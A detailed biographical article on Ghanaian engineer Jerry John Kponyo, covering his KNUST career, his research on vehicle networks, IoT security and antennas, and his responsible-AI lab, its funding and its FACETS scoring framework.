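# Jerry John Kponyo: from telecommunications engineering at KNUST to leading a responsible AI lab

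## Who is Jerry John Kponyo, and how did his career at KNUST develop?

Jerry John Kponyo is a professor of telecommunications engineering at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology (KNUST), a public university in Kumasi, Ghana. Outside his own field, he is best known for his work on responsible AI, which means building and using AI so that it is fair, transparent and accountable, respects privacy, and stays under human oversight. He co-founded the Responsible AI Network Africa (RAIN-Africa), directs the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Lab (RAIL) at KNUST, leads a French-funded project called AI for Sustainable Development (AI4SD), and advises the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

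Kponyo trained as an electrical engineer and came to AI ethics later. He took a doctorate in China on a problem in vehicle networks, then rose through KNUST as examinations officer, head of department, dean of a faculty and dean of the quality office. Since 1 November 2025, he has been acting director of the office that handles research grants.

KNUST was founded on 6 October 1951, according to Mensah (2026) in *KNUST appoints Prof. Christian Agyare as Vice-Chancellor, takes office in August*. A vice-chancellor runs the university. Below the vice-chancellor, provosts run colleges, deans run faculties and heads run departments, so Kponyo's titles mark his rise through this hierarchy. KNUST announces promotions and appointments in an official gazette, the *KNUST Recorder*, which is the most reliable source for dates in his career, though it confirms only some of them. Most of the other details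 come from profiles written by KNUST or his own projects, which are usually undated.

### Education and scholarships

Kponyo finished senior secondary school in December 1996. His KNUST staff profile, *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*, lists three later degrees: an honours BSc in electrical and electronic engineering (June 2002), an MSc in the same subject (July 2006), and a PhD in information and communication engineering (July 2015). He earned the first two at KNUST and the doctorate at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, according to *Jerry John Kponyo*, an author biography that the journal publisher MECS Press posted with a 2018 paper on antennas.

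The achievements page of KNUST's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo* also lists two foreign scholarships. One came from KAAD, a German Catholic exchange service that supports students from Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the other from the China Scholarship Council, a government body that pays for foreigners to study in China. KNUST doesn't link either scholarship to a particular degree. The Chinese one almost certainly funded his doctorate, since that is his only Chinese qualification. It is less clear what the German one paid for, because he has no German degree.

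### Early posts and the visits to France

His earliest dated duties at KNUST are from 2009, six years before his doctorate, but no date was found for his first appointment to the staff. From September 2009 to July 2011 he coordinated the telecommunications engineering programme, which was then part of the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering. He was also academic tutor to the programme's undergraduates and, in the second of those years, the department's industrial training officer. All three roles ended in July 2011, and his next dated duty on campus is from February 2015. He seems to have spent the intervening three and a half years on his PhD, although KNUST does not give his enrolment date.

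After his return, he took on administrative and academic duties in his department and college. KNUST lists him as the department's examinations officer from 2015, and as an internal assessor of postgraduate theses, coordinator of a college-wide course and chairman of the engineering college's website committee. In February 2015 he was a resource person at a staff retreat of the university's quality assurance unit, which he later ran as dean. In early 2016 he joined a committee that reviewed proposals for new master's and doctoral programmes.

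He also coordinated a student challenge with the telephone operator MTN. KNUST describes him as a "key player" in setting up prizes from two other operators, Vodafone and Tigo, for the best telecommunications students, and in a Tigo donation of 5,000 Ghanaian cedis for laboratory equipment. The donation was small compared with the grants he would later manage.

In February 2016 Kponyo also joined a college committee on collaboration with France. From that year until 2019 he visited ESIGELEC, a French engineering school, under a staff mobility programme. He taught postgraduate courses there in business intelligence, the analysis of an organisation's data to guide its decisions, and did research with the school's staff. He is listed as a "visiting Professor" on the main page of KNUST's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo* but as a "Visiting Lecturer" on the achievements page. The second title is closer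 to his rank at KNUST, where he was still a senior lecturer according to the MECS Press biography accompanying a November 2018 paper. Host institutions sometimes use the higher title as a courtesy.

### Head of department and twice dean

Kponyo went on to serve as head of the electrical engineering department, dean of the Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering, and dean of the Quality Assurance and Planning Office. KNUST lists the posts in that order but gives no dates. A department head is generally responsible for one department's teaching, examinations and staff, and a faculty dean for those of a group of related departments. The quality office is part of the vice-chancellor's office and covers the whole university, with no students or discipline of its own.

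In the dean's welcome on the quality office's website, Kponyo described the office's core mandate as coordinating and monitoring institutional planning and the quality of service in all the university's activities, keeping an up-to-date database on staff and students, and taking on any other work the vice-chancellor assigns. When KNUST announced his successor, it said the dean was responsible for the accreditation of academic programmes, the university's quality frameworks, and the monitoring of academic standards. The post took Kponyo out of engineering and into the administration of the whole university, where he stayed for at least two years and probably four.

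The "probably" is there because the gazette gives a date near the middle of this deanship and another at its end, but none for its start. KNUST's *Staff Changes* (2023), the *Recorder* issue for April to June of that year, lists Kponyo as dean of the quality office with a term due to end on 31 July 2023. KNUST extended the term to 31 October, as it did for dozens of other deans and heads, because the University Council had lengthened the academic year. The end date comes from KNUST's *Staff Changes* (2025), which lists Daniel Adjei-Boateng, an aquaculture specialist, as acting dean from 1 November 2025.

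Deans at KNUST commonly serve two-year terms; most of the new deans in KNUST's *Staff Changes* (2022) were appointed from November 2022 to October 2024. If Kponyo's term was also two years, it began around August 2021. A second term from November 2023 would have ended on 31 October 2025, the day before Adjei-Boateng took over. These dates would also fit with the faculty already having a dean other than Kponyo by January 2022. In mid-2023 the faculty's dean was Ahmed Abdul-Rahman, a co-author of the 2018 antenna paper. This timeline is a reconstruction and could be wrong by a whole term. No *Recorder* entry has turned up for the start of either deanship or for the headship.

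The headship and the faculty deanship would then both fall before August 2021. The 2018 biography mentions neither. If it was current when published, he held both posts within less than three years, but author biographies are often out of date by the time a paper appears, so the omission is weak evidence.

The date of his promotion to associate professor is also uncertain. He was a senior lecturer in the biography of late 2018 and "Prof." in the gazette by mid-2023. KNUST uses that title for both associate and full professors, so he became an associate professor sometime between those dates. His name is missing from the promotions that KNUST (2020) announced for October to December 2020 and from those for the same months of 2022, but that rules out only two quarterly lists. KNUST can also announce promotions years after they take effect. The 2022 list includes a professor whose promotion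 took effect in August 2016.

The quality deanship formally changed hands on 1 November 2025, but KNUST's own pages conflict on when the handover ceremony took place. *Prof. Daniel Adjei-Boateng Assumes Office as Dean of QAPO* (2025) gives the date as 28 November, while KNUST's *All News* lists the report of the ceremony as posted on 17 November, eleven days earlier. One of these two dates must be wrong.

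### The grants office and the full professorship

On the same day, 1 November, Kponyo became acting director of the Office of Grants and Research, which helps KNUST's academics win outside funding and manage the projects it supports. In its notice of the appointment, KNUST made the director responsible for strengthening the university's research environment, coordinating grant applications across disciplines, and building research partnerships abroad. His colleagues on another project had already congratulated him publicly on 20 October.

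KNUST's *New Leadership, Same Vision* (2025) records that he took over as director from Philip Antwi-Agyei, who left to lead the College of Science. Antwi-Agyei had introduced proposal-writing retreats and a showcase, the KNUST Research Week and Scientific Conference. According to KNUST, Kponyo promised at the handover to consolidate these gains, strengthen the university's research structures and direct resources to support research. These are typical promises for a new director, and it is too early to judge him on them. He had more experience of applying for grants than most, having held several large international ones.

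The gazette lists Kponyo as "Ag. Director", or acting director, but many descriptions omit "acting". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*, a profile from a British charity, calls him director, as does his own staff profile. No KNUST notice found so far gives the terms of his appointment, but the university did publish those of Emmanuel Akowuah, who became acting director of e-learning on the same day. KNUST appointed Akowuah on behalf of the vice-chancellor, subject to ratification by the University Council, for two academic years, with the possibility of two more. Kponyo's terms are probably similar. If so, "acting" mainly reflects procedure and does not mean that he is a stopgap.

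KNUST's *Staff Changes* (2026), the gazette for January to March 2026, lists him among those promoted to full professor, in telecommunications engineering, with effect from 1 August 2025, but records no new headship or deanship for him. The promotion was backdated by several months, which explains why KNUST could still introduce him as an associate professor when he took over the grants office. His staff profile still gives the lower rank.

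The quality office and the grants office both come under the vice-chancellor. Mensah reported that Christian Agyare would succeed Rita Akosua Dickson in that post on 1 August 2026, for four years. Kponyo therefore began as acting director under Dickson and will serve most of any two-year term under Agyare.

### The KNUST Engineering Education Project

Kponyo also leads the KNUST Engineering Education Project (KEEP), which focuses on digital development and energy. KEEP is part of the Africa Centres of Excellence, a World Bank programme that builds up postgraduate training and applied research at selected African universities in fields that matter for development. KNUST doesn't say when he took the role, but he already held it while he was dean of the quality office, so it has overlapped with at least two of his university posts.

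Sources give two figures for the centre's budget. KNUST Engineering Education Project's *Prof Jerry John Kponyo*, the centre's page on its leader, and New America's *Jerry John Kponyo*, a profile from an American think tank, both give 5.5 million dollars. KNUST gives 5.7 million in his staff profile and in the notice about the grants office. The lower figure seems to be older, because the centre's page still lists him as dean of the quality office, while the pages with the higher figure date from his move to the grants office. KNUST does not explain the difference. The centre may have received a little more money, or someone may have converted or rounded the sum differently.

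The two versions also differ on who funds KEEP. The centre's page names the World Bank as sponsor, while KNUST writes that the Ghanaian government supports it "through the World Bank". Both can be true, because the Bank ordinarily lends to governments, which then pass the money to the universities.

It is hard to judge from outside how well he has run the KNUST Engineering Education Project. The project team called his leadership "transformative for engineering education" in its message of 20 October 2025, *Congratulations Prof. Jerry John Kponyo*, but its members work for him and gave no figures for students trained or laboratories built.

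Kponyo has also held smaller leadership roles in the same area. He formerly coordinated the West Africa Sustainable Engineering Network for Development and was principal investigator of Partner-Afrika, a project with money from Germany's development ministry. He also runs a laboratory in his old faculty. Earlier profiles call it the Emerging Networks and Technologies Research Laboratory and describe its subject as technologies for digital development, one of KEEP's two fields. His current staff profile instead lists him as head of a Quantum Computing and Assistive Technologies Laboratory. It is unclear whether KNUST renamed the first laboratory or gave him a second one.

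## What did he research in telecommunications and networking?

Kponyo's earliest papers on record are about road congestion. His doctorate in China applied AI to a traffic problem in vehicular ad hoc networks (VANETs), in which vehicles exchange data directly by radio, without a fixed network between them. He was still publishing on vehicles in 2023. By then he had also worked on antennas and the security of cheap connected devices, and he later worked on machine learning for images. His KNUST profile credits him with more than 80 articles, but these are mostly team papers, so their methods and results are not his alone.

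### Vehicle networks and the congestion problem

In a typical VANET, each car broadcasts a short message with its position, speed and direction several times a second. Cars within a few hundred metres receive it and can pass it on. A VANET is harder to run than an office network because a car's neighbours change within seconds and all the cars share the same radio channel. When too many cars transmit at once, their messages collide and no car receives them.

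The cars are useful for traffic control because they also act as sensors. When a car takes twelve minutes on a road that normally takes four, it can warn the cars behind it about the jam without cameras or a control centre. But the warning soon goes out of date, and if every driver responds by taking the same detour, the detour jams too.

Two of Kponyo's 2012 papers deal with different parts of this problem. *A Time and Area Limited Epidemic Forwarding Method for Alleviating Vehicular Traffic Congestion* covers how vehicles share traffic reports. In epidemic forwarding, each vehicle passes a message to the vehicles it meets, and limits on time and area keep old or distant reports from filling the channel. *Real time status collection and dynamic vehicular traffic control using Ant Colony Optimization* covers how to direct traffic using such reports. He returned to ant colony optimization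 in *Dynamic Travel Path Optimization System Using Ant Colony Optimization* (2014) and *A Distributed Intelligent Traffic System Using Ant Colony Optimization* (2016).

### How ant colony optimisation works

Ant colony optimisation is a search method in which many simple agents reinforce good routes, modelled on the scent trails of ants. In the standard version, each agent picks a route at random, but with better odds for routes that carry more scent. The probability of choosing route *i* is

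$$p_i = \frac{\tau_i^{\alpha}\,\eta_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j \tau_j^{\alpha}\,\eta_j^{\beta}}$$

Here τ is the strength of the scent and η is an advance estimate of how good the route is, often one divided by its length. The exponents α and β set how much each counts. Because the choice is random, a few agents keep trying the less popular routes, so the colony can detect when one of them improves.

After each round the scent changes in two ways:

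$$\tau_i \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau_i + \sum_k \frac{Q}{L_k}$$

First, a fraction ρ of the old scent evaporates. Then each agent *k* that used the route adds scent equal to a constant Q divided by its travel time L, so quick trips leave more scent than slow ones. Without evaporation, a road that used to be fast would stay attractive long after it had jammed.

An invented example, not based on Kponyo's data, illustrates the rule. Ten drivers choose between a road that takes 4 minutes and one that takes 6. Both roads start with 10 units of scent, half of it evaporates each round, and drivers choose by scent alone. Q is 12, so each trip adds 3 units to the short road or 2 to the long one. The example rounds the expected split to whole drivers. In round 4, an accident blocks a lane on the short road and increases its travel time to 12 minutes, so each trip on it adds only 1 unit.

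| Round | Minutes on short road | Drivers on short road | Drivers on long road | Scent on short road afterwards | Scent on long road afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 28.0 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 23.0 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 12 | 5 | 5 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 10.9 | 20.7 |

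The drivers move away from the jam, but most are not on the long road until its fourth round. Faster evaporation would shorten the delay but make the system more erratic, because a single slow trip would count for more.

A deeper difficulty is that cars slow each other down, while ants mostly don't. Suppose the short road takes 4 minutes with up to four cars on it, and half a minute longer for each extra car. As long as both roads stay in use, the scent settles only when they take equally long. That happens when eight of the ten cars take the short road, and every driver then spends 6 minutes, for a total of 60. If only four had taken the short road, the total would have been 52. So a colony that rewards each driver's fastest trip can lose the whole benefit of the short road. Some researchers have therefore reversed the rule, so that scent repels cars.

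The 2016 paper's subtitle is *A NetLogo Modeling Approach*. NetLogo is free software for simulating large numbers of agents. In *Ants*, a sample model in its library, an ant that finds food carries it back to the nest, dropping a chemical that other ants can smell. Each ant follows simple rules, but the colony as a whole forages in a sophisticated way. A "distributed" traffic system applies the same idea to roads, with no central computer assigning routes.

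The results of such a model depend heavily on the modeller's inputs, including the street layout, the number of cars and the share of drivers who follow the advice. A simulation includes lost radio messages only if the modeller programs them in. In its biography of Kponyo, MECS Press calls the ant work one of his key research interests but gives no figure for time saved, and no record of a trial on real roads has been found.

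Kponyo was an early contributor from Ghana to an approach that groups in several countries were pursuing. Jabbarpour, Malakooti and colleagues (2014) reviewed the already sizeable field in *Ant colony optimisation for vehicle traffic systems*. They argued that ant-based systems are well suited to managing congestion because they scale up and adapt to changing conditions.

### Fewer messages between vehicles

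The ant method needs up-to-date reports from the road, which compete for the shared radio channel. Kponyo's *VANET Cluster-on-Demand Minimum Spanning Tree (MST) Prim clustering algorithm* (2013) addresses this problem through clustering, which divides vehicles into local groups, usually with one vehicle coordinating each group.

A spanning tree is a set of links that connects every vehicle in a group without any loops. Ten vehicles form 45 possible pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2), but a tree joins them all with 9 links. A message sent only along the tree reaches each vehicle once, instead of reaching most of them repeatedly as it would over all 45 links. The tree is "minimum" if its links have the lowest possible total of some measure, such as distance or the risk of losing a message.

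Prim's algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, builds such a tree one vehicle at a time. It starts with any vehicle, then repeatedly adds the link with the lowest weight between the tree and a vehicle outside it, until all are connected. For example, if four cars are in a single lane at 0, 20, 50 and 75 metres and the weight is distance, the algorithm starts from the first car and adds links of 20, 30 and 25 metres, linking each car to the next. The calculation is more useful on a wide road or at a junction, where the right links are less obvious.

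The drop from 45 links to 9 overstates the saving, because radio is a broadcast medium and one transmission can reach several neighbours at once. The tree mainly reduces repetition, since a car at the end of a branch doesn't need to pass a message on. However, any broken link cuts the group in two, and links between moving cars break all the time, so the vehicles must use some messages to repair the tree. According to MECS Press, the algorithm by Kponyo and his team "substantially reduces the traffic overhead" of sharing information between vehicles. The biography doesn't specify how large the saving is or whether it accounts for the repairs.

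In 2017 he co-authored a paper on LiFi, which sends data by rapidly flickering light, as another way for vehicles to communicate. Using light would reduce the load on the radio channel, but a lorry between two vehicles would block the signal.

Two papers from 2023 combine direct radio with the mobile phone network. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) connects nearby vehicles and roadside stations directly, with little delay. LTE, the 4G phone technology, covers far more ground but sends everything through a mobile operator's masts. If a roadside station reaches 300 metres in each direction, a car travelling at 80 kilometres an hour crosses its range in about 27 seconds, so the car may have to change networks often. Engineers call a switch between different kinds of network a vertical handover.

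A car that always uses the stronger signal can flip back and forth between DSRC and LTE near the edge of coverage, losing data at every change. *Heterogeneous Architecture for DSRC/LTE Vehicular Communication Networks* (2023) uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees instead of sharp limits. For example, a signal might count as 0.7 "strong" and 0.3 "weak", and a set of rules then weighs this against other conditions, such as the car's speed or how busy the network is. A second paper that year, *An Optimized Vertical Handover Decision Model for the Heterogeneous DSRC/LTE Vehicular Networks*, focuses on the decision to switch.

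### Security for cheap connected devices

Between 2018 and 2022, Kponyo and his co-authors published several papers on the Internet of Things, the everyday objects and sensors that connect to the internet. The papers cover three common attacks, and the word "lightweight" recurs in their titles because cheap sensors often have too little memory and battery power for ordinary security software.

One attack is the rogue access point, in which an attacker sets up a wireless network that imitates a trusted one and waits for devices to join. Another is denial of service, in which the attacker floods a device with requests until it stops working properly. *Lightweight and host-based denial of service (DoS) detection and defense mechanism* (2020) puts the defence on the device, so the device doesn't depend on a well-protected router, but the defence uses some of the resources the attacker is trying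 to exhaust.

The remaining attack, man-in-the-middle, exploits the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), which local networks use to find addresses. To send data to an internet address on its own network, a device requests the matching hardware address and normally accepts the reply without proof. An attacker who sends a false reply can receive the data, read it and forward it to the real destination without either end noticing. One sign of this is a single hardware address suddenly answering for several internet addresses. A fixed rule can catch this, but harmless network changes can also trigger the rule. In *Detecting End-Point (EP) Man-In-The-Middle (MITM) Attack based on ARP Analysis* (2020), Kponyo's team used machine learning, in which a program learns from examples which patterns to treat as suspicious.

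The false-alarm rate of any such detector matters as much as the share of attacks it catches. On a network with 10,000 harmless ARP replies a day, a 1 per cent rate would produce 100 false alarms daily, and the owner would soon switch the detector off.

### Antennas and radio links

Kponyo has also contributed to more than a dozen papers on small antennas, which small devices need. An antenna works best when its length is a certain fraction of the radio wavelength, often a quarter. Lower frequencies have longer waves, so an antenna that handles several services tends to be large.

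In 2018 Mubarak Sani Ellis, Ahmed Abdul-Rahman and Kponyo, the last of the three named authors, presented a five-band antenna measuring 25 by 30 millimetres. According to the abstract published by MECS Press, they used half of a conventional rectangular radiator for the ultrawideband range of 3.1 to 10.6 gigahertz, which freed the other half for folded strips shaped like a U and a G. The strips handle wireless internet at 2.4 gigahertz, mobile phones at 1.8, GPS at 1.3 and radio tags at 0.95. At 0.95 gigahertz a quarter of a wavelength in air is about 79 millimetres, roughly three times the antenna's width, so the strips have to be folded.

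The team built a prototype and compared its measurements with their simulation, which makes the result firmer than simulation alone would. They called the results "satisfactory", but the abstract gives no figures for signal strength or for how closely the measurements matched the simulation. The stated GPS frequency is a little odd, because the main civilian signal is at about 1.575 gigahertz and another is at 1.227. Whether the antenna would work with a normal receiver depends on how wide its GPS band is.

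He also worked on more speculative radio techniques. Several papers from 2015 concern orbital angular momentum, a property of radio waves whose fronts twist like a corkscrew. In principle, a transmitter can send several streams of data on the same frequency by giving each a different twist. MECS Press reports that preliminary results by Kponyo and his collaborators showed this was possible and might ease the shortage of radio bandwidth. That reading is optimistic, because twisted beams spread out with distance and need careful alignment, and many engineers see the technique as a special case of what ordinary multi-antenna systems already do.

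His team's work on emergency calls was more immediately practical. After a disaster, so many people use their phones at once that urgent calls can get stuck behind ordinary ones. The team was developing a routing algorithm that shortens the response time by giving distress calls priority. Ordinary callers wait longer, which is presumably the right trade-off in a disaster if the network can reliably identify urgent calls.

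### From networks to machine learning

Kponyo moved into machine learning gradually. The ant method already counted as AI, but its designers wrote the rules themselves. The 2020 paper on man-in-the-middle attacks used rules learned from data, and by 2023 he had co-authored work on using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to position drones for better radio coverage. In 2024 and 2025 his work moved beyond telecommunications to household electricity use, faults in power transformers, spoken accents, wounds and breast cancer.

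Several of the newer papers concern medical images. *Attn-DeCGAN* (2025) builds on CycleGAN, a method that converts images from one type to another, such as from one kind of medical scan to a different kind. It is useful when a hospital has many images of both types but few pairs from the same patient. One neural network, G, makes the conversion, a second, F, converts the result back, and two more networks score how realistic the images look. Training penalises the difference between the original image *x* and its round-trip version:

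$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert$$

The paper adds "attention", which lets a network give more weight to the relevant parts of an image, and a way to make its output more varied. Variety matters because such systems are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce nearly the same image whatever the input. Kponyo also co-authored a 2025 review of remedies for that problem. A converted image can look realistic and convert back to the original well, yet still be medically wrong. A network can add or remove something that resembles a tumour and still score well, so doctors would need to check the converted images against real scans before relying on them.

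*AfroPALM* (2024) addresses the adulteration of palm oil in West Africa, where some sellers brighten the oil with Sudan dyes, industrial colourants that are not permitted in food and may cause cancer. Laboratory tests can detect the dyes but are slow and expensive for a market trader or an inspector. Kponyo and his co-authors used what they call an end-to-end deep learning approach, in which a neural network classifies the oil directly from the raw input, without an expert first choosing which features to measure. The method needs many samples of pure and adulterated oil from the region's markets, because a network trained under one set of conditions can fail when the oil, the container or the lighting changes.

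## How did a network engineer come to lead a responsible AI lab?

Kponyo's first known role in responsible AI was helping to launch the RAIN-Africa network at an online workshop on 28 May 2020. He was then dean of KNUST's Faculty of Electrical and Computer Engineering, which set up the network with the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). IEAI's report on the workshop, *RAIN-Africa could not have been launched at a better time…*, is also the earliest dated evidence that he was dean. Twenty months after the workshop, KNUST announced that he would direct a new lab with a million Canadian dollars (CAD) in funding.

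### The partnership with Munich

The two universities already worked together on engineering. TUM's *A Responsible AI Network* (2020) begins its account of the partnership with an all-wheel drive for rural Africa. By August 2020 the universities were extending their work to water, energy, the environment, mobility and global health. RAIN-Africa was one of several joint projects.

It had four founders, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz und Ethik zusammenbringen* (2023), an article in TUM's research magazine, Faszination Forschung. Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics, had directed the IEAI since 2019. Caitlin Corrigan, who ran the institute's research and administration, had long worked on sustainable development in Africa. Laud Ammah was a doctoral student at TUM. Kponyo was the only founder based at an African university.

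They wanted to connect African researchers with companies, governments and civil society, and start joint projects on the ethical and social effects of AI. Corrigan argued for a regional network on the grounds that most research had been about North America and Western Europe, while the same system can have different effects elsewhere. One example in the magazine is software that finds informal settlements in satellite images. A city can use it to include those settlements in its planning, but a government that would rather hide them can use it to send in bulldozers.

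Participants in the network's meetings also debated what "responsible" means. Corrigan described the influence of ubuntu, an ethical tradition strongest in southern Africa that treats a person as inseparable from the community. On that view, people may have a duty to share their data with a health app that protects everyone, whereas many European ethicists would start from the individual's right to refuse. At one conference, participants discussed whether developers have a responsibility to release a useful but imperfect health app quickly, because some patients live far from any hospital. That argument is harder to accept if the app's mistakes harm those same patients.

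At the launch, Lütge argued for ethics, saying that AI without it "won't fly". In his reported remarks, Kponyo focused on opportunity, saying that AI was driving a fourth industrial revolution and that African countries could gain a great deal from it.

RAIN-Africa's events are its best-documented output. RAIL reported that an online workshop on 7 April 2022 had speakers from Ghana, Uganda and Burkina Faso. By 2023 the network had also held a conference in Kumasi with Kponyo's new lab. No list of research projects that grew out of the network has been found.

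### How the lab got its money

Kponyo described how the new lab, RAIL, began when Matthew Smith of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public funder of research in poorer countries, visited the campus. According to KNUST's report of his remarks, the lab grew out of a 2020 proposal that reviewers liked but IDRC could not fully fund. Smith and his colleagues then approached other donors, including the German development agency GIZ. Smith said during the visit that the proposal had stood out as innovative and ahead of its time.

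KNUST's announcement, *A CAD $1 Million Grant Has Been Awarded To The College Of* (2022), gives more of the credit to the faculty. Abdul-Rahman Ahmed, who was dean by then, said he had put the team together to answer IDRC's call, with help from the grants office that Kponyo now runs. The team's eleven members included the head of telecommunications engineering. Kponyo was principal investigator, the researcher who directs the work and answers to the funder.

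The two accounts are only just compatible, because IDRC did not launch the programme behind the call, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) Africa, until December 2020. Either Ahmed had become dean by about then, or Kponyo was remembering an earlier draft.

KNUST put the joint grant from IDRC and GIZ at CAD 1 million over three years. IDRC's project page, *Responsible artificial intelligence lab*, gives CAD 550,800 over 32 months. If that is IDRC's share alone, GIZ supplied roughly CAD 449,000, which would mostly reconcile the two sums and fit Kponyo's account of a shortfall. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading talent development* confirms that GIZ co-funded the lab, but none of the sources found states how much GIZ contributed.

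The later figure of CAD 2.4 million probably reflects the lab's second phase. RAIL names IDRC, GIZ and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) as the funders of that phase but gives no amount. If 2.4 million is a running total, the second phase added about 1.4 million. If it covers the second phase alone, the lab has received about 3.4 million from this group of funders.

### What the lab promised and what it delivered

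RAIL held its inception workshop at KNUST on 5 May 2022. KNUST reported that Kponyo set out three aims: to learn how to develop and apply responsible AI tools in computing, medicine, farming and ecology; to bring public universities and companies closer; and to help the most vulnerable communities benefit from AI. KNUST was to share computing, research and training with Université Alioune Diop de Bambey in Senegal, the University of Cape Verde and The Gambia Technical Training Institute. IDRC lists Ghana, Senegal and Cape Verde as the project's countries, but not The Gambia. Little evidence has turned up of what any of the three partners received.

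KNUST had also promised short courses, a master's programme in data science and machine learning, support for doctoral students, and policy advice. The doctoral support is the easiest to confirm. According to RAIL, GIZ's FAIR Forward programme sponsored four students, Amina Salifu, Albert Dede, Julius Adinkra and Matthew Cobbinah, who were due to graduate in computer engineering in November 2025. The lab later announced that all four had earned their degrees. It has also run training workshops and contributed to Ghana's national AI strategy.

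No notice has been found that the promised master's programme opened. RAIL reported that several of its research assistants have graduated with MPhil degrees, but the only one whose subject is known took hers in computer engineering. IDRC marks the first project as completed and lists a report by KNUST among its outputs. That may be the final report, but no public text of it has been found.

The best outside evidence is FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025), a review of the wider AI4D programme. FCDO funds the programme, so its praise needs some discounting, but its counts are specific. In the year to March 2025, AI4D's grantees produced six new labelled datasets, and three came from RAIL: recordings of Ghanaian-accented English, measurements from a farm plot under solar panels, and annotated pictures of diseased leaves. All 513 dataset downloads FCDO counted were of RAIL's data. Seventeen researchers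 at the lab were working on devices for people with disabilities, including a wheelchair with AI and aids for people with impaired sight or hearing.

RAIL also used its leaf pictures in a public competition to build models that recognise diseases of tomatoes, maize and peppers. The models had to be small enough for a phone, and the winning models could work offline. The three prizes totalled 130,000 Ghanaian cedis.

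In January 2025, Kponyo said that the lab's success should be judged by how far it improved people's lives, not by its number of papers. By that test, there was little evidence of success yet. FCDO counted 1,100 people reached by AI4D's innovations in the year to March 2025, but attributed them to a separate network on maternal and reproductive health. Although Kponyo chose the test, it is a little unfair to the lab because AI4D's labs exist mainly to train people.

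### A score for responsible AI

RAIL's most distinctive product is FACETS, a framework for scoring how responsible an AI project is. The letters stand for fairness, accountability, confidentiality, ethics, transparency and safety. FACETS adds confidentiality and safety to an older list, FATE. RAIL reported that Kponyo presented the framework at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States on 7 October 2022, and asked that anyone using it also credit CITADEL, an AI centre in Burkina Faso, and the University of Dodoma in Tanzania. He argued that a numerical score "limits subjectivity" and lets people compare AI systems across countries.

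FACETS follows a project through four stages. "Envision" covers the choice of problem and the involvement of the people it affects, and the other three cover the data, the model and its deployment. Developers answer questions at each stage and receive a score. The weights are 30 per cent for envisioning, 20 for data, and 25 each for model and deployment. If the total is an ordinary weighted average, as those percentages imply, then

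$$S = 0.30E + 0.20D + 0.25M + 0.25P$$

where E, D, M and P are the scores for the four stages, with P for deployment.

The few public scores come from RAIL's *AI4D NETWORK OF LABS WORKSHOP ON FACETS FRAMEWORK*. AfroPALM, the lab's project on adulterated palm oil, received 80 per cent for envisioning and 92 per cent for data. These are worth 24 and 18.4 points, or 42.4 out of a possible 50. Without the other two scores, its total could be between 42.4 and 92.4. The report also gives 68 per cent for I-SEE, a project for people with impaired sight, but it is unclear whether that is a score or the share of the stage completed.

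Projects that meet the standard get a green badge, and those that need more work get a red one. Developers can display the badge on their products, according to RAIL's *Data Upskilling for Africans by Africans*. No public copy of the governing document, which should contain the questions and the pass mark, has been found. So outsiders can't tell how the six values are scored at each stage, or whether two assessors would give the same project the same score.

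The pass mark matters because an average lets high scores at some stages make up for failure at another. A project with full marks for its first three stages and none for deployment would still score 75. One of RAIL's own projects, an app for victims of partner violence, shows why that could be dangerous. Users can hide the app on their phones and log in anonymously, Kponyo says in RAIL's *Prof. Jerry John Kponyo shares insights on Ethical AI in Ghana*. If the hiding failed, excellent training data would not help the victim. A separate minimum for each stage would stop high scores elsewhere from making up for such a failure, and FACETS may already have one.

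The weights are also a matter of judgement, so some of the subjectivity moves into the design of the scorecard. The scorecard can still be useful, because a lab that has to answer the envisioning questions may talk to the people affected before it builds anything. Kponyo said his team did this with an island community before installing an AI-driven electricity grid there.

In November 2023, RAIL asked other labs to try the framework, and Kponyo told MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, that he wanted as many as possible to use it and send feedback. RAIL has since run the workshop for the AI4D labs, where the presenters discussed adding automatic recommendations and a check for gender bias. The suggestion to add a gender-bias check is surprising because the framework begins with fairness and RAIL's first grant had a focus on women. RAIL's *FACET Framework* describes a plan to score innovations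 from the other labs as well in a second phase.

The only known uses are still RAIL's own projects and one demonstration. RAIL reported that Henry Nunoo-Mensah, the lab's programmes coordinator, took an online audience through an assessment of ChatGPT in January 2023, but it did not give the result. He can't have had much information for the data stage, since OpenAI had not published what it trained the system on. No score from a lab outside RAIL has been found.

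### The French project

On 15 January 2025, RAIL unveiled Kponyo's AI4SD project, which covers farming, health, energy, education, illegal mining, inclusion and new businesses. According to RAIL's *Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development (AI4SD) Project Unveiled*, the French Embassy in Ghana and the French Development Agency committed 1.03 million euros to the project. Kponyo said at the event that RAIL had grown from a small team to over 50 research fellows, eight PhD candidates and six MPhil candidates.

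KNUST described AI4SD as a ten-month project, but it was still running at its first anniversary in February 2026. By then it had set up robotics clubs in schools and a coding programme for women at two technical universities. Its researchers had also worked with the national grid company on predicting transformer failures and with the Ghana Atomic Energy Commission on monitoring crops by satellite. News Ghana's *KNUST’s One-Year-Old AI Project Is Already Treating Sick Crops and Dirty Water* calls the results working tools but doesn't give figures for how many farmers use them or how much water has been cleaned.

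That month, *France backs Ghana's AI future with €12m investment at KNUST* (Boateng, 2026), a contributed article on the news site GhanaWeb, reported the launch of a second phase worth 12 million euros over three years. That figure is probably wrong. FCDO and Kponyo's staff profile both put the embassy's funding at 1.03 million euros, although both may have got this amount from RAIL. No statement of the amount by the embassy itself has been found.

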